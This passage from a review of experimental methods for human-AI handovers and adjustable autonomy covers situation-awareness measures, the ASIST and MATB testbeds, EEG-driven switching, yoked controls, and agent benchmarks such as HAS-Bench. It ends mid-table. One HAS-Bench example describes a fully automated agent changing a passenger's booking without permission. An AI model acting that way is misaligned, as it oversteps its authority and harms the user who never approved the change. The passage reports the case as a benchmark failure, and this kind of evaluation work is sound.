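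Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening. Cummings and Mitchell give the usual three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding them, and predicting what comes next. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) has people rate themselves. The scores combine as

SA = *U* − (*D* − *S*),

where *U* is understanding, *D* is the demand on attention and *S* is the supply of attention. On the short form, each gets a rating from 1 to 7. Someone who gives 5 for understanding and 4 for supply scores 6 if demand was 3, but only 3 if demand was 6. The second person claims to have understood just as much, so SART partly measures workload. A more basic weakness is that people don't know what they have missed. The operator who never saw the crane may report excellent awareness.

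Freeze-probe tests avoid self-rating. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks questions. For the drones, the questions might be which one has stopped, why, and which will need help next. The software checks the answers against the state of the simulation.

This gives much better evidence of what a person knew, but the test can interfere with a handover. The pause gives the operator time to think, and the questions hint at what to look for when the simulation resumes. Because the screen is blank, the test also partly measures memory, even though an operator who knows where to look on the display may not need to remember everything. A real drone in flight can't be paused at all. In 2007, Crandall and Cummings considered it an open question how to measure awareness objectively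 without disturbing people.

One compromise is to use freezes in some runs and time the handovers in others. In every run, the log can also provide an indirect measure, the delay between a perturbation and the operator's first relevant action. A long delay may mean that the operator noticed but was busy elsewhere, so the log should record what else needed attention at the time.

To measure trust, a testbed should both question people and record their behaviour. *Artificial Trust Communication in a 2D grid-world Collaborative Search and Rescue Scenario*, a public dataset, pairs people's logged decisions with their answers about trust in and satisfaction with an artificial teammate. Both are needed because an overloaded operator may let software they distrust take over, while an operator who trusts the software may refuse because they enjoy flying. It is useful to record how often people accept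 the machine's offers when it would do well and when it would do badly. A high acceptance rate in both cases suggests that they aren't judging its ability.

A team can be rated well and still perform poorly. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared human, mixed and AI-only teams in a simulated emergency and found that perceived team cognition and performance diverged. Researchers who used only questionnaires could therefore choose the wrong team arrangement.

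### What sensors could add

Sensors appeal to experimenters because they record continuously and the operator doesn't have to answer questions. *The ToMCAT Dataset* contains two kinds of brain measurement, heart rate, skin conductance and eye tracking from 40 three-person teams on simulated rescue missions in *Minecraft*. Chen and colleagues cite a review of methods for measuring trust, including heart-rate variability and brain activity.

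A heart-rate trace alone doesn't measure workload or trust, because the heart also speeds up when a player laughs or argues. Pupils, too, respond to a brighter screen as well as to harder thinking. Eye tracking is more directly useful because it shows whether the operator looked at the warning. Olsen and Goodrich cite experiments in which gaze patterns differed significantly between kinds of activity, but they add that eye trackers are hard to use in many places where robots work.

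A sensor adds valid information if it improves predictions made from the log and the questionnaires. For example, the experimenter could use those records to predict which handovers will go badly, then add heart rate and check whether the predictions improve for people whose data weren't used to build the model. ToMCAT's recordings could support such a test for teamwork, but they can't show whether a sensor predicts a bad transfer of control, because its teams are all human. Until a sensor passes the test for handovers, it is better used as an extra measure than as the trigger for a switching policy.

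### The ASIST testbeds

The ASIST programme built some of the best recording tools in this field. In its third study, three people search a collapsed building in *Minecraft* for injured victims. They play two 17-minute missions, each beginning with two minutes of planning.

| Role | Main job | What only this player knows |
|---|---|---|
| Medic | Stabilizes victims | Type of injury |
| Engineer | Clears rubble and frees trapped teammates | Which rooms are likely to trap people |
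| Transporter | Moves victims fastest | Whether a room contains victims, from the doorway |

Victims with minor or moderate wounds are worth 10 points and critical ones 50, and each type has its own safe zone. The medic needs a second player to wake a critical victim, so the most valuable rescues require two people in the same place. If part of the building collapses during a mission, the engineer has new rubble to clear. If the signal is lost, the players lose their maps.

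All the software shares a message bus, a channel where each program can read what the others post. For example, the game posts a message when a player finds a victim. Small programs called analytic components read these messages, calculate measures during the mission and post the results back to the bus. The measures include the time between finding a victim and completing the rescue, how long players spend trapped, and how much of their effort goes into their own role. Asiala and colleagues note that developers can write new components.

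This design would suit a transfer log well. A testbed could post a message whenever control changed hands, and a component could time how long the new party took to act effectively. The switching policy could then use the result during the mission.

*Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) Study 3* (Huang, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) covers 113 teams, each with an AI adviser, a human adviser or none. The researchers published the surveys, testbed messages, audio, video and machine transcripts, along with example analyses and the material needed to repeat the experiment. They warn that the transcripts are imperfect.

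Researchers are still using these data. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) sorted 222 missions by 111 of the teams into eight groups, using only the words in the transcripts. The groups' average scores ranged from 421 to 635. Given the first 10% of a transcript, the method predicted the mission's final group correctly 47% of the time, compared with 15.8% for always guessing the largest group. Given the first half, it was right 90% of the time. Part of that rise is automatic, because the final group is based on the full transcript, which includes the half already read. But the result at 10% suggests that a switching policy could use conversation as a warning sign.

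The same analysis shows why a testbed should record a baseline before the treatment starts. Teams without an adviser had 16 of their 28 missions in the top three groups, compared with 9 of 28 for teams advised by the University of Southern California's agent. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that stronger teams happened to end up without an adviser. But they grouped the missions by what people said while the advisers were active, so the advice itself could have caused some of the difference. With about 14 teams per condition, chance could also explain much of the difference. A short scored mission before any advice would have helped separate these explanations.

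*Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports that the AI advisers' messages helped when they gave objective information to the right person at the right time, while messages meant only to motivate people made teams perform worse. In ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), Adam Fouse of Aptima, a company that worked on ASIST, says the AI's ability to supply the right information at the right moment was "a bit limited". He was describing advisers built before today's language-model agents.

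The fourth study used the Dragon testbed, in which three players share resources and dispose of bombs while coping with fires and injuries. Players reply to the AI's advice by choosing from set responses, which makes it easy to count how often they accept it. The ASU Library Research Data Repository holds the study's public dataset, dated 7 February 2024, alongside data from the second and third studies. According to ASU News, Arizona State University's researchers gathered data from 1,160 *Minecraft* games across the programme.

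The planned period of support for Dragon is over, and the data may well outlast the software because researchers can reuse them without running the game. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), for example, used ASIST data to evaluate a system that simulates whole teams with language models.

The main limitation for adjustable autonomy is still that the AI only gives advice. The records can show when the AI gave advice and whether people followed it, but they contain no transfer of control between a person and a machine. Asiala and colleagues suggest that AI agents might be able to fill the three roles and name existing *Minecraft* agents that developers could adapt, but Sonalysts later decided that the architecture ruled this out. Even if an agent could play the engineer, it would need a way to give up the role halfway through a mission.

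## Comparisons that isolate the effect of adjustment

Adjustable autonomy might beat every fixed-level baseline on the pylon route because the switches were well timed, or because rest from flying helped the operator regardless of when it came. To rule out the second explanation, an experimenter has to add a condition in which the operator gets the same amount of rest at other times.

### What each comparison shows

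| Comparison condition | What happens in it | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed level | The level never changes; the experimenter tests every level and uses the best | Whether changing the level beats leaving it alone |
| Random switching | The level changes just as often, but at random times | Whether the gain depends on when the changes come |
| Yoked control | Each person receives another participant's exact changes | Whether the changes have to fit the person's state |
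| Operator's own switching | The person decides when to change the level | Whether software switches better than the person |
| Best policy computed afterwards | The experimenter works out the ideal switches from recorded runs | How much room for improvement the task leaves |

Full manual control is only one of the fixed levels to compare against, and often a weak one. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues) cites an experiment in which automatic switching improved people's performance on a steering task by about 15% over fully manual control. This shows that some automation helped, but leaving it on throughout might have helped more.

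A comparison with random switching is necessary because switching can affect people even when its timing doesn't depend on them. *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which a steering task alternated between manual and automatic control on a fixed cycle. The six pilots steered better with 15-second cycles than with 30- or 60-second ones. In a similar experiment with nine people, the shortest cycle again gave the best steering but also the highest workload.

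The best policy computed afterwards gives a ceiling. If *A* is the score of the policy under test, *F* the score of the best fixed level and *O* the score of the best possible policy, the policy has captured a share

(*A* − *F*)/(*O* − *F*)

of the available gain. In the invented task with calm and emergency phases, *F* was 75 and *O* was 77 after the cost of switching, so a policy that scores 76 has captured half of the gain.

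### How a yoked control works

In a yoked control, software watches one participant and changes the level of autonomy according to that person's state. A partner then does the same task and gets the same changes at the same times. Suppose the first participant's task becomes automatic at 2:10 and manual at 3:05. The partner's task switches at those times too, even if the partner is struggling at 3:05. Both people get the same number of switches and the same minutes of automation, so a difference between the first participants and their partners, averaged over enough pairs, should come from how well the timing fitted the person.

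Yoking tests only whether a policy responds usefully to the person. If the crane blocks the route at the same moment in both runs, a switch prompted by the crane suits both operators equally well, so an experimenter needs random switching to test whether the policy responds usefully to the task.

A yoked control can't replace the fixed-level baselines, because badly timed switches can do harm. A group whose switches fit their state may outperform their yoked partners only because the partners kept losing control at awkward moments. Both groups might still do no better than people whose level never changed.

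### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Frederick Freeman, Peter Mikulka, Lawrence Prinzel, Mark Scerbo and colleagues ran yoked experiments on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a simplified cockpit that NASA introduced in 1992. Its four subtasks share one screen.

| Subtask | What the person does |
|---|---|
| System monitoring | Watches two lights and four scales and presses a key when one goes wrong |
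| Tracking | Uses a joystick to keep a drifting cursor on a target |
| Communications | Retunes a radio on request, ignoring messages meant for other aircraft |
| Resource management | Turns eight pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks near 2,500 units |

Tracking is the subtask that experimenters usually switch between manual and automatic. In automatic mode, the software moves the cursor back to the target.

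MATB spread because it is cheap, people with no flying experience can learn it quickly, and experimenters can leave out any subtask. It needs only a computer and a joystick, and NASA published the original code. A Google Scholar search in April 2018 found 681 publications that referred to it. *The use of multi-attribute task battery in mental workload studies* (Prasetyo, 2024) says that nobody had systematically tracked how researchers use MATB, and calls for a critical appraisal.

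The original MATB was written in a version of BASIC that is now obsolete. The source code of NASA's 2011 replacement, MATB-II, was not freely available, and several laboratories wrote their own variants, which differed in ways that outsiders couldn't check. OpenMATB, a free version in Python, addresses this. A plain text script sets the time of every event and can turn a subtask's automation on or off, and the program logs each run in detail. An experimenter could yoke two participants by copying the switch times from one person's log into the other's script.

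MATB is too simple to include much of what makes a handover difficult. When tracking returns to manual, the person can see the cursor and start steering at once, without having to find a robot on a map or learn which rooms an agent has already searched. Neither the person nor the automation has private information, and they have no joint problem to solve. MATB is therefore good for studying how switches affect workload and attention, but of little use for studying what one party has to tell the other.

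### Switching driven by brain activity

Prinzel and colleagues used an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to decide when to switch. Their software calculated an engagement index,

20*β*/(*α* + *θ*),

where *β*, *α* and *θ* are the signal's power in three frequency bands. *β* covers the fastest waves of the three, and a higher index is meant to indicate a more engaged person. Every two seconds, the software averaged the index over the previous 20 seconds and compared it with a baseline recorded while the person sat quietly.

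Under the negative feedback rule, the software automated tracking when engagement was above the baseline and returned it to the person when engagement was below, which should keep engagement steady. Positive feedback did the reverse, which should push engagement to extremes. The researchers randomly assigned 36 students to three groups of 12. Everyone tracked the cursor while counting high-pitched tones for 16 minutes under each rule or its copied schedule.

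| Group | Tracking error | Workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Own EEG drove the switches | 8.55 | 63.70 |
| Yoked partners | 11.06 | 88.04 |
| Same number of switches at random times | 10.45 | 88.50 |

The EEG group did significantly better on both measures. Its members spent about equal time in automatic and manual modes under either rule.

These averages combine the two feedback rules, so they understate the benefit of negative feedback. Prinzel and colleagues report that the EEG group rated its workload at 72.50 under negative feedback and 87.66 under positive, but those figures average 80.08, which matches the average for all 36 people rather than the EEG group's 63.70. If ratings in the other two groups changed by equal amounts between the rules, the published variance figures imply that the EEG group's workload was about 44 under negative feedback and 84 under positive. The same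 equipment gave almost no relief when it switched at the wrong moments, which is good evidence that timing mattered.

The experiment had no fixed-level baseline. Constant automation would presumably have kept the cursor closest to the target, so handing tracking back to the participant is worthwhile only if it helps with something else. There is some sign that it helped with counting tones, since under negative feedback the EEG group counted about 94 of the 96 high tones and their yoked partners about 87. *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation* (Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues, 2003) reports the same pattern from the same three conditions, but it may describe the same experiment, so counting it as a replication is risky.

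Bailey and colleagues tested the idea with a heavier workload. Participants tracked the cursor, managed the fuel, watched for failures in an automated monitoring system and tried to remember the readings on surrounding dials. In one experiment, EEG signals triggered the switches under negative feedback. In the other, participants pressed the space bar to automate tracking for ten seconds. Each experiment had 40 students, half of them yoked partners, and the researchers excluded four who couldn't do the tasks adequately.

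| Measure | EEG-driven | Yoked partners | Own switching | Yoked partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8 | 127.7 |
| Failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Dials recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Workload | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5 | 60.5 |

In the EEG experiment, none of these differences between groups was significant. Among people whose questionnaire answers suggested they trusted automation too readily, those with EEG-driven switching recalled more dials than the yoked partners. But the design allows tests of 67 effects and interactions across the five measures, and about three would be significant by chance alone.

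Bailey and colleagues point out that earlier positive results from Freeman's group came from comparing negative feedback with positive feedback. Positive feedback is designed to destabilize people, so it is much easier to outperform than a neutral rule. This doesn't explain the 2001 result, because that study included yoked partners. A more likely reason is that the 2001 participants had little to do besides tracking, so relief from it made a large difference. The two studies also set the baseline differently. Bailey and colleagues took theirs from 20 minutes of practice on the task. *An evaluation of an adaptive automation system using a cognitive vigilance task* (Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues, 2004) applied the same index to a different task, in which participants watched for a green letter K for 40 minutes.

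More surprisingly, people who switched the automation themselves managed the fuel significantly worse than partners who had the same automation at the same times, and they reported significantly more work. The burden of deciding when to ask for help seems to have outweighed the benefit of good timing. An experimenter could separate the effect of the decision from that of the button press by prompting the partners to press the space bar at the scheduled moments.

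The space bar may have been an unusually poor control, though. Each press made tracking automatic for only ten seconds, and most people used it so little that tracking was automatic about 7% of the time. Bailey and colleagues suggest that longer periods might have worked better. They also found that people who switched more often tracked worse, but this may be because people who track badly have more reason to switch.

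In a direct comparison of the two experiments, workload was about 20% lower when EEG drove the switching than when people switched for themselves. This comparison lacks the main advantage of yoking, because the two groups may have had different amounts of automation.

### Practice, skill and order

Practice can produce a gain that looks like the effect of adjustment. This could have happened in STAR-SKY, where the flights were in a fixed order. Differences in skill can also hide a real gain. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) says that most earlier studies ignored training and competence. In one earlier study that gave people ten minutes of training, performance under manual control varied greatly.

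Chiou's group ran into these problems in a 2015 pilot study, *Towards the principled study of variable autonomy*, which used sensor noise and a second task to handicap a robot and its operator. Participants explored the arena in different directions, so they had different maps at any given time. Changes in daylight affected the video image, and the robot's top speed varied with its battery charge.

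*Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) therefore moved the arena into a simulator and gave everyone the same finished map. Each of 24 participants drove the robot to the far end and back in three conditions: by joystick only, by clicking destinations only, and with a button to switch between the two. The order of the conditions varied across participants, covering all six possible orders. Before starting, each participant had to complete a training course in each condition, within a time limit and without a collision, while coping with both handicaps.

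The instructions needed the same care. When the researchers told pilot participants to do both tasks as well as they could, some ignored the mental-rotation puzzles and others guessed. In the main experiment, the instructions gave the puzzles priority, and participants lost points for wrong answers. Data from 23 people were usable.

| Measure | Joystick only | Autonomy only | Operator switches |
|---|---|---|---|
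| Time (seconds) | 429.6 | 483.9 | 413.6 |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Time plus 10 seconds per collision | 453.9 | 490.0 | 419.2 |
| Workload (out of 100) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

Switching was significantly better than either fixed level on the combined score. With a penalty of 10 seconds per collision, the better fixed level is the joystick, but above about 30 seconds it would be autonomy. Switching is better than both at any penalty because it was faster than the joystick and had no more collisions than autonomy. It required more work from operators than autonomy alone, perhaps because they had to keep deciding whether to drive themselves.

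The autonomy condition wasn't completely fixed, because operators could use the joystick briefly to free a stuck robot. This helped the baseline, so it can't explain the advantage of switching. The experiment had no random or yoked condition, but random switching would probably have done badly in an arena where each handicap clearly favoured one driver. The experiment is strong evidence that trained operators can switch well when the reasons to switch are obvious.

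The evidence that software should share the switching is weaker. Seven months later, 16 of the same people returned to the arena to try two versions of a program that switched when the robot's progress fell too far below the expected speed.

| Who could switch | Time (seconds) | Switches per run | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (earlier experiment) | 418.5 | 10.4 | 43.6 |
| Software only | 392.3 | 3.1 | 28.9 |
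| Operator and software | 374.2 | 13.6 | 33.2 |

Chiou and colleagues alternated the order of the two new conditions, but operator-only switching always came first, seven months earlier. They acknowledge that learning may have affected the results. Practice seems a serious rival explanation for why runs in the shared condition were 44 seconds faster, since the software started only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches. The researchers had also tuned the software on operators' earlier runs in that arena. They ran a follow-up with a real robot in a different building, partly to exclude learning effects, and they claim the advantage of sharing only for the simulation.

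People's switching habits were stable across the seven months. The number of switches each person made in the earlier experiment correlated at 0.85 with the number they made in the shared condition. This is a good reason to have each person do every condition, so that frequent and reluctant switchers don't end up in different groups by chance.

Rotating the order removes steady improvement from the averages, but not every effect of order. Someone who starts with the switching condition practises both ways of driving, while someone who starts with the joystick practises only one. An experimenter can check for this by comparing only people's first runs, but this requires many more participants.

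### How many people an experiment needs

The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is as large as the experimenter assumed. If each person does both conditions, the number of people needed is roughly

*n* = 7.85/*d*² + 2,

where *d* is the average difference between the conditions divided by the standard deviation of people's individual differences. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the usual 5% threshold for significance with 80% power. The 2 is a correction for small samples. With separate groups, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² + 1 people.

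| Effect (*d*) | People who each do both conditions | People in each of two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 176 |

In the last column, *d* is relative to the spread of people's scores, so the two columns describe the same effect only when a person's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5. A higher correlation makes the paired design even more efficient.

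An experiment with 24 people, like the one in Blocks World for Teams, can reliably detect only fairly large effects. The lack of a significant benefit from EEG-driven switching is weak evidence that there is no benefit. With 18 people per group, Bailey and colleagues' experiment had 80% power only for effects of about 0.96 standard deviations or more. It found a workload difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, which would take roughly 200 people per group to detect reliably. The 2001 experiment had only 12 people per group, and a small experiment that does find a significant effect tends to overestimate it.

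Changing the task can take less effort than recruiting more people. In the invented task, switching reduced the gain from 10 points to 2. If the standard deviation of people's differences is 10 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 200 people, but detecting a 10-point gain takes only 10. Easier handovers would bring the number of people needed closer to 10.

Running each condition twice also helps if most of the variation is noise between runs. Averaging two runs could then raise an effect of 0.3 to about 0.42, which cuts the number of people needed from 90 to 46. It won't help if the variation comes from real differences in how much people benefit.

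Each extra baseline requires more runs per participant or more groups, so few laboratories can run every comparison with adequate statistical power. A sensible design specifies two baselines in advance, the best fixed autonomy level and either yoked or random switching, and uses a sample large enough to detect the smaller of the two expected effects. A short preliminary study can identify the best fixed level.

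### What another laboratory needs to repeat a run

A second laboratory should be able to set up the same session from published material alone. It needs the exact software version, the written definition of each level and a scenario file with the time or place of every event. If events are random, it also needs their seeds, the numbers that make a program generate the same sequence again. Hardware settings should be published too. Prinzel and colleagues report that they set the joystick's sensitivity to 60% of its maximum, and a different setting could easily change a tracking score.

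A description of the switching rule has to include its thresholds and where they came from. Chiou and colleagues give the error threshold for their software, 0.07 metres per second, and explain how they derived it from operators' earlier switches. They also released the code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. For yoked and random conditions, the laboratory should publish each participant's actual schedule, because nobody can reconstruct a schedule from an average number of switches.

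Other researchers also need the training procedure and its pass mark, the exact instructions, each participant's order of conditions and the reason for every exclusion. If a laboratory excludes one member of a yoked pair, it should say what it did with the other. Laboratories should also release the logs and questionnaire answers for each run, with names removed. If these were available for the 2001 experiment, readers could check which participants the workload averages describe.

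## Testbeds for language-model agents and simulated users

A software agent built on a language model uses tools to read files, run code, change bookings and send messages. It shares decisions with a person much as the drone does, but control passes between them mostly through text rather than a joystick. The agent asks a question or requests approval, or the person interrupts with a correction or takes over a step. In many tests a second language model plays the person, the reverse of a Wizard of Oz study, in which a person plays the machine.

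The product's design determines which of these moves are possible. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator (level 1) directs all the work, and a collaborator (level 2) can take over from the agent at any time. A consultant (level 3) gives feedback but may have no way to take control. An approver (level 4) only approves actions and clears obstacles, and an observer (level 5) has only an off-switch. Users don't always know which role they have. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) cites a study by Shome and others in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over.

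*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple switching policy for such agents. The agent should refer a decision to a person if

*p* < *τ* or *a* ∈ *I* or *c* > *B*,

where *p* is the estimated chance of success, *τ* a confidence threshold, *a* the next action, *I* the set of irreversible actions, *c* the cost and *B* the amount the agent may spend alone. Ordinary code can check the last two conditions. The first needs an estimate, which usually has to come from the agent, and an agent that has misunderstood the task may be very confident. A testbed therefore needs tasks in which the agent is wrong and has no obvious sign of it.

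The policy also ignores how busy the person is. People now run several coding agents at once, so agents have to wait for attention, and similar waits lowered the fan-out estimates for drones. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this mathematically. An agent that lacks a fact can keep searching, which may spare the person an interruption, or it can ask and compete with the other agents for attention. Once the agent has done all it can without the fact, the best policy uses two thresholds for the number of failed searches to decide whether it should search again or ask.

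### Asking and being interrupted

Two benchmarks from April 2026 test opposite directions of transfer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that the agent needs and measures whether it notices the gap partway through the task and asks. Without a tool for asking, agents solve almost none of the tasks, which confirms that the missing information is necessary. The paper also trains a 32-billion-parameter model to ask more selectively, using a reward called Ask-F1.

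An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Here, precision is presumably the share of the agent's questions that were worth asking, and recall is presumably the share of gaps it asked about. If a task has three gaps and an agent asks twelve questions that cover all three, recall is 1 but precision is only 0.25, so F1 is 0.4. F1 therefore penalizes an agent that asks about everything, while a plain success rate would reward it.

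*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests user interruptions in 165 web tasks, such as shopping or managing code. The agent may call its language model up to 30 times per task. Partway through, a simulated user adds to the request, revises it or retracts part of it. The agent may have more to undo after a later interruption, so experimenters should report results by the interruption's timing as well as its type.

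Many related tests build on τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for a simulated shopper or airline passenger. It has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, scored mainly on whether the database ends in the correct state. The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk, but in its successor, τ²-bench, the customer can also act on the shared system, for instance by changing a setting that the agent can't access. In Collaborative Gym, the person and the agent can both act without taking turns.

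In *HAS-Bench*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) judge that τ²-bench and Collaborative Gym only partly let an experimenter vary how much the human takes part. They built their own benchmark to vary it systematically.

### HAS-Bench

Wu and colleagues started with 2,749 tasks from τ²-bench and MultiAgentBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. They narrowed these to 301 and adapted them into 397 scenarios: 94 in retail, 100 in telecoms, 31 in airline service, 115 in coding, 30 in research and 27 in bargaining. The human's role follows a five-level scale.

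| Level | The human's part | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| A1, full automation | None | Yes |
| A2, minimal input | Answers or approves at a few key points | No |
| A3, equal partnership | Works back and forth with the agent, mostly by answering its requests | Yes |
| A4, agent-assisted | Leads, and can step in unprompted | Yes, in a limited form |
| A5, human-driven | Stays in charge throughout, with the agent on call | No |

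The human can supply missing information (clarification), correct a plan or draft (feedback), or approve, block or take over an action (control). Wu and colleagues classify each human message by its effect. For example, "Don't send that" is control if it stops a message the agent is about to send, while a complaint that the draft is too informal is feedback.

They illustrate the levels with a passenger who wants to move a booking to the cheapest flights a day later. The passenger wants economy but doesn't say so. At A1 the agent fails because it asks nothing, keeps the original business cabin and changes the booking without permission. At A3 it asks about the cabin and the flights, shows the passenger the new itinerary and gets permission before making the change. At A4 it also succeeds, but takes 50% more turns. It also asks about the airport, the price and the dates, and requests permission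 to look up the booking.

HAS-Bench measures both results and process.

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 | Share of tasks that meet every criterion in a single run |
| Task Score | Average partial credit |
| Delivery Rate | Share of runs that produce something to grade within the step limit |
| Safety Rate | Share of authorization tasks with no protected action before approval |
| Rescue Rate | Share of A1 failures that succeed when a human takes part |
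| Clarification quality | Whether the agent's questions are precise and necessary |
| Feedback utilization | Share of feedback that changes what the agent does |
| Control request justification | Whether requests for permission are warranted |
| Action Safety Rate | Share of runs in which every action by the agent is safe |
| Initiative entropy | How evenly the parties share the initiative, from 0 to 1 |
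| Human Intervention Rate | Human's share of all steps |

Initiative entropy is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log *n*,

where *pᵢ* is participant *i*'s share of the steps that move the task in a new direction and *n* is the number of participants. If the agent takes three of every four such steps and the human takes the fourth, *H* is 0.81. An even split gives 1.

### What the human added

From A1 to A3, Pass@1 rose by 8.4 points on average. The figures below give the six domains equal weight.

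| Agent | Pass@1 at A1 | Pass@1 at A3 | A1 failures rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.7% | 35.6% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.1% | 23.8% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.9% | 20.8% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.0% | 20.5% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 0.4% | Under 1% |

Part of this gain comes from information that the A1 agent had no way to get, such as the passenger's preference for economy. The four-level experiment in Blocks World for Teams had a similar problem, since information changed along with authority. Wu and colleagues recognize this problem and compare A1, A3 and A4 only in coding and research, where the agent has the specification or goal from the start.

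The rescue rate counts only tasks that changed from failure to success. GPT-4.1's airline results imply that the human's participation rescued two tasks and broke four, and DeepSeek-V3's telecoms results imply that it rescued two and broke seven. A testbed should always report both the rescued and the broken tasks. It should also run A1 twice, because some failed tasks might succeed on a second attempt without any human help.

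On the 35 authorization tasks, the Safety Rate rose by 26.9 points on average. Much of this increase comes from how the measure is defined. At A1 the agent cannot request approval, so it can count as safe only by never taking the protected action. At A3 the participation policy routes medium- and high-risk actions to the human, so some of the improvement may come from the platform rather than the agent's judgement. The measure also requires only that approval come before the action, so a simulated user who approved everything without reading it would produce the same score. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents that depend on approvals.

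### A human who speaks first

The comparison with A4 used only GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Domain | A1 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (115 tasks) | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research (30 tasks) | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The last increase in research, from 66.7% to 70.0%, is a difference of one task. Moving to A4 turned eight failures into successes and seven successes into failures, a split that chance might produce. The evidence is stronger in coding, where A4 turned 19 failures into successes and 6 successes into failures. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

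A language model acting as judge attributed all 13 broken tasks to the simulated user's message. It classed seven messages as premature, six of them in research, and the other six as redundant or distracting. This is plausible because A4 was much simpler in this experiment than its name suggests. The simulated user sent one prewritten message with relevant information at a fixed turn, whereas a real colleague would usually look at what the agent was doing first.

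A4 also differed from A3 in telling the agent to give unprompted input high priority and in setting a lower threshold for involving the human in risky actions. The gain could therefore come from the extra information, its timing or the changed instructions. Sending the same message at a random turn in some runs would isolate the effect of timing. Putting it in the opening request would show whether the human needed to speak up midway.

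Most importantly for adjustable autonomy, the level never changes during a run, so the benchmark doesn't test a policy that starts at A1 and moves to A3 when the agent gets into trouble. It does test transfers of control within a level, because individual decisions pass to the human at A3, for example when the agent requests approval.

The results give a rough idea of how much choosing the level well might help. A4 solved 94 of the 145 coding and research tasks, and A3 solved 13 that A4 didn't. Choosing perfectly between the two for each task would have solved 107, which is 9 percentage points more than A4, the better fixed level. That is probably an overestimate, since each task ran once at each level and some of the differences will be luck. Choosing a level before a task starts is also easier than changing it halfway through.

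The missing levels also limit the comparison. Wu and colleagues left out A2 because it is close to A1, and A5 because it reduces the agent to an assistant. But A2 is the level closest to the common arrangement in which an agent works alone and stops only for risky actions. Without A5, the experiment has no baseline in which the human leads throughout, so it can't show whether sharing the work is better than using the agent merely as a tool.

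### Which channel helped

Wu and colleagues also sorted the tasks into six patterns by the reason a human is needed, and ran GPT-4.1 with one channel at a time. The table gives the Safety Rate for authorization and the share of A1 failures rescued for the other patterns.

| Why a human is needed | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human holds facts that the agent lacks | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
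| The request leaves out a requirement | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| An action needs authorization | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |
| Several people must agree | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| A draft needs checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changes midway | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |

In five of the six patterns, one channel alone beat all three together. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra channels can add redundant or badly timed exchanges. This may be right, but the evidence is weak. For authorization, the best single channel leads by 35 tasks to 34. For the other four patterns, in the order shown, the rounded percentages would fit groups as small as 27, 24, 34 and 29 tasks. In groups of that size, the leads would be one, two, four and two tasks.

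The comparison also favors the single channels, because it takes the best of their three noisy results but only one result for the full set of channels. Choosing the best channel on one set of tasks and scoring it on another would correct this, as it does for levels of autonomy.

The claim that different tasks need different channels is more believable. Clarification worked best when a fact or requirement was missing, feedback when there was a draft to correct, and control when an action needed permission. A switching policy should therefore choose what to ask for as well as when to ask.

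The process measures are harder to interpret. In coding at A3, the agent's questions scored 0.99 out of 1 for quality, but it acted on only 20% of the feedback. The paper gives two figures for the human's share of the steps in GPT-4.1's runs, 32% and 22% for coding and 20% and 7% for research. These may be different calculations with the same name, so a laboratory that wants to compare its own figures would have to recompute them from the logs.

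### One model in three roles

GPT-4.1 is the default simulated user, the default judge and one of the five agents, an overlap that could favour agents from the same family. On the research tasks, Pass@1 rose by 53.3 points for GPT-4.1 and 33.3 for GPT-4.1-mini, while the other three agents gained nothing. Wu and colleagues explain Claude Sonnet 4's lack of gain differently, noting that it delivered a proposal on 86.7% of these tasks but consulted the human less than any other agent in any domain. A judge biased towards its own family's style could produce the same pattern.

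To check the simulated user, they repeated 60 tasks with other models in that role.

| Agent | Simulated user | Pass@1 at A1 | Pass@1 at A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
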